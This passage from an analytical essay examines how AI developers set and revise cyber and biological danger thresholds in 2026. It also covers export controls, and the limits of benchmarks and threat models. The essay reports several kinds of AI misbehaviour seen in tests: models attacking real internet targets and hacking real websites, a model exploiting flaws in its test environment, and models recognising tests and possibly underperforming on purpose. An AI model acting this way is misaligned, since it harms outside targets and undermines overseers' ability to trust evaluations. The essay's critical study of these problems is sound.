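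The simulated networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. OpenAI's High level partly depends on the ability to attack well-defended systems. In this case, the tests were nearly saturated but still could not measure an ability that mattered in the threat model.

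### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only invited organisations could use, but broader filters against misuse. Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export controls as unprecedented.

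The government published almost no evidence for the order. Lutnick's letter cited export laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg. The stated danger was that someone might divert the models to foreign military intelligence (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Six days after the order, officials still had not explained it, and House members from both parties asked them to (Duncan, *Washington Post*, 2026).

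An unnamed senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gave the most specific account, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to vulnerabilities in Fable 5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* also connects the order to reported ways around Anthropic's safeguards. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls testified in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required.

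Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not clear what changes had persuaded the government.

No official cited a benchmark score in public. Officials named an actor, foreign military intelligence, and seem to have had a route in mind, through weak safeguards. This is the beginning of a threat model, but it lacks an estimate of what the actor could do with these models that it couldn't do without them. A person close to Anthropic told reporters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, the new information in those three days was probably about the filters. A capability score could not have given warning of a filter problem, because filters can fail without the model becoming more capable.

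### Why Anthropic has no cyber threshold

Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability to keep investigating, and planned to ask experts how far models would help defenders as well as attackers. Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws, so a threshold that led Anthropic to restrict that skill would also hurt security teams. The policy is also meant for catastrophes, and most cyberattacks do less damage than a pandemic and are easier to recover from.

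These are probably the main reasons for the omission. They are good reasons to choose different safeguards for cyber risk or to set the threshold high, but weaker reasons to have no threshold, especially now that OpenAI has written and used one.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* criticises Anthropic's report for giving no chapter or rating to cyber risk, which the post says drove more of the report's changes than any other danger. For example, Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from general release because of its hacking ability, and wants to keep customers' data for 30 days partly to spot attacks spread over many requests.

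Anthropic acted, and it was stricter with Mythos Preview than OpenAI was with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated High and then released with safeguards. But a company with no written threshold can decide not to act next time, and outsiders would have no promise to hold it to.

The change that the blog post discusses most is that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic did this mainly because of tests AISI ran in late July, although it thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". AISI gave several models internet access, removed their usual safeguards and ran one challenge 122 times. In ten of the runs, models took action against real targets on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

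The scores had given no warning of this, because they measure whether a model can complete an attack, not whether it will stay within the exercise. A small hint came in February, when OpenAI staff read the records of GPT-5.3-Codex's test runs and found that in two scenarios the model had exploited unintended weaknesses in the test environment. After OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, the model solved one scenario in the intended way and failed the other, so the published pass rate does not show this behaviour.

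OpenAI declared its next cyber threshold in September, when it designated its Astra model as Critical.

| Date | Event | Earlier warning from scores | Earlier warning from threat models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | AI does most of the work in an espionage campaign | One alert, for another company's model | The kind of attack, but no date |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model as High | Yes, about three months ahead | They determined which tests counted |
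| April 2026 | Mythos Preview completes a simulated network attack | The direction, but too slow a pace | No date |
| June 2026 | US government restricts two models | None made public | A named danger, with no published analysis |
| July 2026 | Models act against real targets during tests | No | Not this behaviour in a test |
| September 2026 | OpenAI designates a model as Critical | The direction, but leading tests were nearly saturated | OpenAI had defined a Critical level in 2023 |

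### Did removing attack material make Kimi K3.1 Pro safer?

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so anyone can download and modify them. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never reached the most serious outcome in a test based on 41 software flaws, while the best models reached it on an average of 20. But K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, so a score of zero on one hacking test did not rule out success on another.

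Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training. Moonshot found that hacking ability rose steadily as it increased post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its attempts. Moonshot removed both before releasing the weights, but kept general coding tasks.

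Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that on Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real flaws in software, the released version succeeded at 81 percent of the tasks. Another version, whose training data Moonshot had not cut in this way, scored 90.5 percent, while the earlier K3 scored 33.3 percent.

The cut doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, but its effect on an attacker depends on what the attacker needs. For simplicity, the table assumes that the model is equally likely to succeed on every task and that the result on one task doesn't affect the result on another.

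| What the attacker needs | Without the cuts | Released version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on one particular task | 90.5% | 81% |
| At least one success in two tasks | 99% | 96% |
| Success on five tasks in a row | 61% | 35% |

The cuts would hinder an attacker who has to get through several defences in turn, but would barely hinder one who can pick whichever target turns out to be weak. The benchmark score can't show which kind of attacker is more common or does more harm, so addressing that question requires a threat model.

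Removing attack material may also target the wrong bottleneck. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that K3 trailed the best closed models more in staying reliable through long operations than in basic security knowledge. General training on long coding tasks probably improves that reliability, and Moonshot greatly increased such training. Moonshot also reported that an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so an attacker who wanted this skill could have downloaded that model instead.

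AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) provides an outside check, comparing the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. K3.1 Pro was the first open model to reach this level, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. So the cuts did not keep K3.1 Pro below the level of a model that had been at the frontier in June and that Anthropic had offered only by invitation.

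This result is compatible with Moonshot's stated aim of not advancing the best hacking ability available anywhere. The company argued that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders too.

Scores did give a useful warning here. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that in July AISI estimated open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. K3.1 Pro came out a little over four months after Mythos 5. Anyone who followed the gap could have predicted roughly when people would be able to download a model with similar hacking ability, and defenders could have used those months to prepare.

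The released model is probably somewhat less dangerous than the version without the cuts, and much more dangerous than K3. It is still unclear how much the cuts achieved, because AISI's comparison covers only the released version. Moonshot could find out by running both versions on the same simulated networks.

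## What have companies done when the evidence was unclear?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both put stronger biological safeguards on models because they could no longer rule out that the models could really help a novice make a known weapon, although neither company had established that any of them could. Anthropic used a different default for novel weapons. Twice in 2026, it judged that a model was below the threshold because the evidence that the model had crossed it seemed too weak, but it added some safeguards anyway.

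### Why Claude Opus 4 got stronger safeguards

In 2025 Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into preset packages called AI Safety Levels. Until May of that year, all of Anthropic's models had Level 2 protections. Level 3 was designed to stop people from misusing a model for weapons, and to stop anyone short of a well-equipped state from stealing its weights. A model needed Level 3 if it reached a threshold for helping novices that was close to today's CB-1. Anthropic explained that it also required Level 3 when it had not yet determined that a model was far enough below that threshold, which put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to release the model with weaker protections.

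Anthropic had been able to make that case for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the model did somewhat better than its predecessors on stand-in tasks for weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company therefore decided, before its next leading model, Claude Opus 4, was finished, to launch it with Level 3 safeguards whether or not the company had found them necessary by then. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the safeguards before it had to.

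The Opus 4 system card lists the tests Anthropic ran, including an uplift trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help, long virology tasks, virology questions with images, a test of evading a safety screen, and several sets of more general biology problems. Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of these. It did better on the virus acquisition tasks, behaved more worryingly in the expert sessions, and used tools better. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

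The tests could distinguish between two new models, but they couldn't show whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic was still evaluating it on the day of release and said it might remove the safeguards if they turned out to be unnecessary. Such removals never became routine, and by June 2026 the provisional safeguards had become the default for Anthropic's leading models. When the company assessed a much stronger model that month, it still found it "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold".

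The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. Because a model's weights are very large, this limit would slow down a thief trying to copy them. The classifiers used some extra computing power and blocked some legitimate questions. Anthropic later described the overall burden as reasonable, which makes the decision easier to understand, since a light precaution takes much less evidence to justify than a burdensome one.

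### What Epoch AI thought the tests measured

The Opus 4 decision prompted Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of the biological tests of eight AI companies. Automatically marked questions with fixed answers made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Epoch AI found nothing published by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek about whether they ran such tests.

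Most of the publicly described question sets were nearly saturated, and Epoch AI found high scores on them very hard to interpret. One common test uses errors planted in a published laboratory protocol, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it isn't clear how much danger a good score indicates. Epoch AI considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative because its questions are harder and closer to practical work, but was still reluctant to infer uplift from any test of this kind.

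A different problem with the unpublished tests was that outsiders could not interpret the scores. In Anthropic's trial on acquiring a weapon, people with only the internet scored 25 percent, and Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. If scores stopped at 100 percent, the largest possible improvement was fourfold, so no model could have reached that threshold. The scale may have gone higher than 100 percent, but Anthropic published neither the range of scores nor the marking scheme. Epoch AI accepted that some secrecy is sensible in this field, but it couldn't see how revealing the maximum score would help an attacker.

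Epoch AI also considered the likely objections of the most sceptical experts, who stress the physical skills that people learn only by doing and the difficulty of getting into a well-equipped laboratory unnoticed. The written tests barely covered either. Epoch AI thought the first objection was somewhat overstated, since virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles. A possible reply to the second is that a fair number of people already have access to a laboratory.

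It concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still "largely justified" in adding the safeguards. These conclusions are compatible because Anthropic did not have to prove danger, which would have required stronger evidence. It only had to be unable to prove safety, and the evidence was good enough for that.

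### OpenAI does the same for ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, two months after the Opus 4 decision, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry under its own framework and turned on the safeguards for that rating. In August, OpenAI did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model, while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

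Both companies relied partly on the same kinds of virology questions and reached the limit of that evidence at about the same time, so their decisions do not independently confirm that the models had become dangerous.

OpenAI also extended the precaution to smaller models. By mid-2026 it was treating all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High in biology, including the fastest and cheapest. That may well be right, but the rating no longer distinguishes OpenAI's strongest model from its cheapest.

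### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026 Anthropic said that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing those tests wasn't a strong argument that the risk was high either, and Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". Laboratory trials such as Active Site's had not resolved the ambiguity, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the results came in.

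When the evidence about its own models was unclear, Anthropic could add the safeguards anyway. But its plan had also depended on governments and competitors. When it wrote the first version of its policy in 2023, it hoped that once a model reached a threshold, it could show them its evidence and persuade them to act as well. A company that can't rule out a risk has a good reason to protect its own model, but little evidence to persuade a competitor to spend money.

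Two other problems were unrelated to testing. The political climate had moved away from safety rules and towards competitiveness and growth, and the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for much more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic had left Levels 4 and above largely undefined. It could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

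Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy centred the process on written arguments. Previously, Anthropic had to decide which level a model needed and then apply that level's safeguards. Now it writes a Risk Report explaining how its models' capabilities, the threat models and the safeguards fit together, and how much risk remains. According to the contents list of one of these reports, the chapter on known weapons covers the threat, the relevant models, their capabilities, the safeguards and the overall risk, in that order. The Level 3 safeguards stayed in place, and Anthropic still uses the name.

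A written argument suits unclear evidence better than a level from 1 to 5 does, because Anthropic can write that a risk is probably low and explain why it isn't sure. But it still has to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Under the old rule, the model got the stronger safeguards if the evidence was inconclusive. With a written argument, the people who write it also decide how to treat the doubt, which makes it easier for them to change the standard.

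### Mythos 5 and the threshold for novel weapons

The effect of that change became visible in June 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 against CB-2, the threshold for replacing a scarce specialist on a well-funded team. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models" and placed the model near the threshold.

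The strongest evidence that the model might be over the threshold came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using AI models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the disease in question, and the other three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

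Six teams are too few to show that generalists with the model do better than specialists with it. If the two groups were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five. But for CB-2, equal performance would already be worrying, because it would mean that the model had made up for what the generalists didn't know. A bigger problem with the design is that no team worked without the model, so the generalists may have done well because they were unusually good, or because the task needed less specialist knowledge than its designers thought.

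Anthropic had other signs that Mythos 5 was highly capable. It did better than its predecessors at predicting which altered versions of a harmless virus shell would assemble correctly, and it kept doing well when testers supplied misleading training data, which had made earlier models less accurate. Several experts reported that it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

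However, Anthropic found two weaknesses that it considered disqualifying. The model reliably combined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced anything reviewers thought was really new. It also had poor strategic judgement, going along with plans after noticing flaws in them and missing how errors build up over a long project. In a separate trial, five teams of three people used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and all of their plans had critical gaps.

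Anthropic's more general reason for caution about the high scores was that AI models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. This is true, and the biology and coding trials of 2025 both support it. But a company could use the same argument against almost any impressive result from a short exercise. If Anthropic always discounts such results, it is hard to see what test before a release could convince it that a model had reached CB-2.

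The wording of the threshold also mattered. Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2 before Mythos 5 came out. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text covered helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new text requires the model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it also thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up the work of well-resourced expert teams on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. Under the earlier wording, it would have been much harder to argue that such a model was below the threshold.

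A model can make an attack more likely without replacing anyone, because a team that already has its specialist can still succeed more often with a good assistant. CB-2 as now written covers one important way the risk can rise, but Mythos 5 seems to have raised the risk in another way.

### Who had to prove what

For CB-1, Anthropic classified Mythos 5 as over the threshold by default, "without compelling evidence to the contrary". For CB-2, it looked for evidence that the model was over the threshold, found some, and decided that the model's weaknesses outweighed it. The same evidence can lead to different decisions depending on the burden of proof. Suppose staff think there is a 30 percent chance that a model is over a threshold. They have to treat it as over if they may clear a model only when the chance is below 5 percent, but they can clear it if they have to treat a model as over only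 when the chance is above 50 percent.

Under Anthropic's May 2025 rule, a model near the threshold would have needed Level 4, the next level up, because nobody had shown that it was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic had never fully defined Level 4 and suspected that it could not achieve that level alone.

Cost may explain part of the difference. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent 100 units of harm if the model is dangerous. It is worth having when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 percent. If the safeguard costs 30 units, the chance has to be above 30 percent. So it can be reasonable to demand more evidence before taking a more expensive step. But a company may also find its evidence less convincing as the safeguards become more expensive, without noticing it.

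Anthropic added new safeguards to Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model, even though it had placed the model below CB-2. Classifiers restrict advanced biology research and pass such requests to an older model. Researchers who want the full abilities have to apply and show that their work is beneficial. Anthropic admitted that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, and at first the classifiers diverted even very basic biology questions.

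The security of the weights did not improve in the same way. Anthropic kept its Level 3 controls, and thought that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting access to the unprotected model. This is a serious admission, because CB-2 is about well-resourced teams. Anthropic did not believe that such states were currently prioritising this, and rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

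*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* takes these safeguards as a sign that companies make many of their important decisions before it is clear that a threshold has been crossed. That seems right, and it makes the official finding less important than it looks. Anthropic would probably have handled users' requests similarly if it had found that Mythos 5 was just over the threshold.

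### Three chemists and five biologists

Claude Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2 and again applied the expanded safeguards. Some of the evidence looked more reassuring than in June, but it came from very few people.

| Exercise | Mythos 5, June | Mythos 5.1, September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting a crop | Six biologists; generalists came first and second | Five biologists; specialists slightly ahead |
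| Ratings by biology experts | Two rated it at least as useful as a knowledgeable specialist | Median of 2 out of 4 |
| Ratings by chemistry experts | At or near specialist level | Two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert; one gave it 0 out of 4 |

On Anthropic's scale, 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, 3 means using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it offers rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The three chemists' ratings amount to 3, 3 and 0. Their median is 3 and their average is 2, so the result depends on how one treats the rating from the chemist who found the model almost useless.

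Anthropic was somewhat reassured that no expert had yet given any model a 4. But if one in ten suitable experts would give a model a 4, a panel of nine would still have about a 39 percent chance of including none of them.

In the crop exercise, the specialists' lead was small. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The specialists' remaining advantage was spotting small technical problems that the model hadn't mentioned.

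The automated tests barely helped Anthropic decide. On a task in designing and predicting biological sequences, Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 people from the top of the US job market for this work. Anthropic treats such results as necessary but not sufficient for CB-2. It based its conclusion on the two weaknesses it had found in June and two more from the expert sessions. In those sessions, the model sometimes misrepresented the findings of published studies, and it produced laboratory plans that ignored the limits it had been given.

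The experts had used an earlier version of the model without its usual refusals. Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version than in the released model. This lowered Anthropic's confidence a little, because testing a weaker version makes the released model look safer than it is.

Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2. They objected mainly that the decision depended so heavily on the subjective judgements of possibly fewer than ten experts. They also suspected poor elicitation in the sequence task. Human participants had two to three hours, which the reviewers estimated was worth two to ten times the computing budget Anthropic gave the model. Finally, they objected that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside test for chemical and biological weapons, although it had let an outside organisation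 test the model for risks from automated research.

That last objection is probably the most important. Outsiders could not question the experts or read the sessions, so Anthropic had to persuade only itself before the release. A larger panel would make the ratings less erratic, but the company would still choose the experts, write the scale and decide which weaknesses were disqualifying.

### OpenAI looks for a measure of creativity

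Anthropic's case for both models rests largely on the models' lack of original ideas. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new methods OpenAI tried for examining GPT-6.2's ability to come up with such ideas.

In a test called Bio-Probe, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the answers. However, the sample is small. If a model predicted 15 of the 21 results correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 86 percent, which would show very good judgement.

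EUREKA-Bench, another of OpenAI's tests, measures how well a model can invent new methods for prediction tasks in biology, with separate grades for each method's performance and originality. OpenAI built it because open-ended creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that nobody had anticipated. This partly addresses the problem of routes missing from a causal threat model. Analysts can't test for a route they haven't thought of, but they may be able to test whether a model is good at finding new ones.

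An outside company, Sequitur Research, tested how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out by itself. The project would take several weeks in a real laboratory and included recovering from mistakes. OpenAI has not yet set a score that would count as worrying, so the result can inform people's judgement but can't act as a trigger.

OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of the model without safeguards would give them dangerous ideas. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge who is looking for a direction. They found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. Anthropic's experts found the same weakness, and it's useful to have it reported by people working for a competitor too.

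But it is weaker evidence about skilled attackers. When chemists tested Mythos 5, Anthropic found that those who knew more got more out of the model. A test with minimal prompts may therefore miss what a trained team could draw out, and trained teams are the main concern with novel weapons. The models' weakness at novel reasoning also may not last. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 has improved at novel mathematical and scientific reasoning, and if it improves in biology too, both companies will lose their best argument.

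### What observed misuse adds

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September 2026, provides a different kind of evidence, about what people had tried to do with the company's models. It covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its case studies involve biological research that could have helped someone develop weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. In one, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus.

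Anthropic banned accounts even though it could not determine whether the users' research was legitimate. It did so because missing a real plot could have had severe consequences, The New York Times reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. This put the burden of proof on the users, some of whom may have been ordinary scientists.

These cases are relevant to how many people would try to cause harm, one of the quantities in a causal threat model that experts find hardest to estimate. They show that people with scientific training have asked for help with this kind of work, but it's possible that none of the five cases, all of them, or any number in between involved someone who meant harm. The cases also can't be used to calculate how common such requests are, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and its monitoring will have missed others.

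The cases provide even less evidence about what the newest models add. None of the biological cases involved a Fable or Mythos model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). The stronger safeguards may have put people off, or the models may have been available for too short a time.

Anthropic used the report to explain why its safeguards had changed. It now thinks its 2025 models, including Opus 4, were "well below" the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The precaution of May 2025 was about novices, so this doesn't make it a false alarm. ABC News quotes the company as saying of its current models that "we cannot make that same assurance", so the doubt it once had about novices now extends to sophisticated users.

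Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. If investigators establish what even a few of these researchers were trying to do, threat modellers will have a confirmed case to check their estimates against, which the tests have not provided.

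## Which kind of trigger is easier to check and harder to game?

A promise to add safeguards is more useful to outsiders if they can tell when the company has to keep it, and if the company can't easily delay that moment. Benchmark scores are easier to check, while threat models are harder to game by training a model to a test. Companies have revised both kinds of trigger when their models came close to meeting them. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits measured partly by a single number, and Anthropic's chief science officer replied that the number would be easy to game.

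### What outsiders can repeat

Anyone with access to a model can run a public test on it and compare the result with the company's. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, for example, describes how the independent tester runs each test in its index, including the prompts and the rules for extracting answers. Public tests are also usually cheap to run, and the company can set the score that acts as the trigger before it trains the model.

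But a test doesn't stay useful for long. The index has nine current tests, and Artificial Analysis has moved 14 older tests or versions to a legacy list, including some of the leading maths and science tests of 2025. A company that had written one of those into its framework would probably need to replace it by now and set a new limit for the replacement.

The company has to set the test conditions as well as the score. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro did better on the FrontierML benchmark when they had more computing power and data. Two honest testers with different budgets could therefore disagree about whether the same model has crossed a limit. A rule can specify the budget, the tools and the number of attempts, but an attacker could exceed those limits.

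Outsiders can't rerun a threat model this way. They can read the argument and look for gaps, as METR did with Anthropic's February report, but much of the evidence is secret and the conclusion depends on how someone weighs it.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. A model's benchmark scores and the danger it poses may rise together when nothing depends on the scores. But once a high score leads to expensive safeguards or a delayed release, the developer has a reason to lower the score without reducing the danger.

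A company facing a danger limit on a benchmark wants a low score. It could remove training material that resembles the test, put little effort into elicitation, or find reasons to discount the worst results. Benchmarks usually have the opposite problem, because developers want high scores and may train on questions like those in the test, which makes the scores too high.

This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a model is slightly over the limit, and chance variation puts one test run in four below it. If staff run the test ten times and accept the lowest result, the chance that it falls below the limit is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent. They may sincerely believe that something went wrong in the other nine runs. A rule that fixes the number of runs in advance and uses the average would prevent this kind of selection.

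A score can also fall more than the danger does. This may have happened when Moonshot removed attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on the company's hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Moonshot was trying to limit hacking ability rather than to pass a test, but if a framework had set a limit of 85 percent on that test, the change would have brought the model under it.

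A company can also fit its work to a threat model. Anthropic's August report lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and argues that none of them is likely to succeed. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic chose the pathways itself and designed its defences with them in mind, so doing well against them is poor evidence about pathways it did not list. The pathways would be more informative if they worked like a held-out test set, which the builders of a system never see while they are building it. Outside experts could write such scenarios and show them to the company only after it had finished its defences.

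### When a model recognises a test

A test is less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than in ordinary use or hold back some of its ability. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated.

Anthropic thinks that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines the company's assessments of misalignment. Mowshowitz expects it to undermine them much more if the model is dangerous. That seems right, since a dangerous model has the most reason to behave well when observed.

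Suppose a safe model passes a behavioural test 99 percent of the time, while a dangerous model always passes when it recognises the test and passes 20 percent of the time when it doesn't. If the dangerous model never recognises the test, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by about 5. If it recognises the test half the time, it passes 60 percent of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds by 1.65. If it always recognises the test, a pass is no evidence of safety.

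Tests of ability are less affected when a model knows it is being tested, because it can't solve a hard problem by pretending. A high score is still good evidence of ability, but a low score is harder to trust because the model may have underperformed on purpose, and companies use low scores to clear models. Threat models that take test scores as inputs have the same weakness, though they can also include evidence of what the AI model does in ordinary use.

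### Thresholds that moved as models approached

It is hard to train a model to satisfy a threat model, because the argument also covers the attackers, their resources and the defences against them. But the company can rewrite the threshold instead. In 2026 Anthropic changed the wording of its automated-research threshold in February, April and July, and revised CB-2 before it released Mythos 5. Each of the four changes made the threshold it applied to harder to reach.

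The February change is the most awkward for Anthropic. That month, one of its tests could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher, and the new policy dropped the threshold for entry-level research. GovAI points out that if a model had reached the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic no longer promises to make that case, although its Risk Reports may cover some of the same material.

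Mowshowitz now takes such thresholds seriously but not literally. If a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or otherwise ignore it. If a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, he expects the company to act as though the model had crossed it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have both made good release decisions so far, but that companies should honour their thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons not to count it.

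Anthropic says it clarified its thresholds and that the new wording describes more precisely what it was worried about. This defence has some merit, because the February wording of the research threshold left unclear whether doubling researchers' productivity would meet it, and the April wording makes clear that it would not. Mowshowitz finds the new research wording harder to parse but acceptable. He is more worried about CB-2, which now depends only on whether a model can replace scarce experts.

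However, a threshold can become more precise without becoming harder to reach. If each clarification were equally likely to make a threshold easier or harder to reach, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four made it harder. That pattern is suggestive but fairly weak evidence, because three of the changes were to the same threshold and may have come from the same line of thought. Anthropic also announced in November that it had met the research threshold, which would be unlikely if it only wanted to avoid crossing it.

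The risk of gaming probably also depends on what a company must do once a threshold is crossed. Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since that could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. According to GovAI, the February policy commits Anthropic to much less at the research threshold. The company has to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it says are not hard commitments. A company is more likely to be honest about crossing a threshold when doing so requires little of it, but such a threshold also gives less protection.

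Companies can change numerical limits too. xAI, for example, dropped the cyber limits that Grok 4 had exceeded. But anyone can see when a number changes. To notice that a written threshold has become weaker, a reader has to compare two versions of the text and know roughly what the newest model can do. A company could make this easier by judging its current model under both the old and new wording and publishing both results.

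### What evaluators can check from inside

Anthropic's argument about misaligned models depends partly on its claim that it would notice serious misbehaviour in its logs. Outsiders can't check that claim from the published argument, and Mowshowitz gives a reason to doubt it. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet on 141,006 occasions, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

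Ordinary outside review might not have caught this, and Anthropic's trust had not asked for a review of the August report. GovAI concluded in March that Anthropic would effectively be "grading its own homework". Anthropic held that no well-established organisations existed to do more. GovAI replied that a commitment to work with such organisations would help to create them.

By September Anthropic had a more ambitious plan. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes embedding evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor three measures:

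- how much of the research AI does;
- how well people oversee AI agents;
- how the company divides its computing power.

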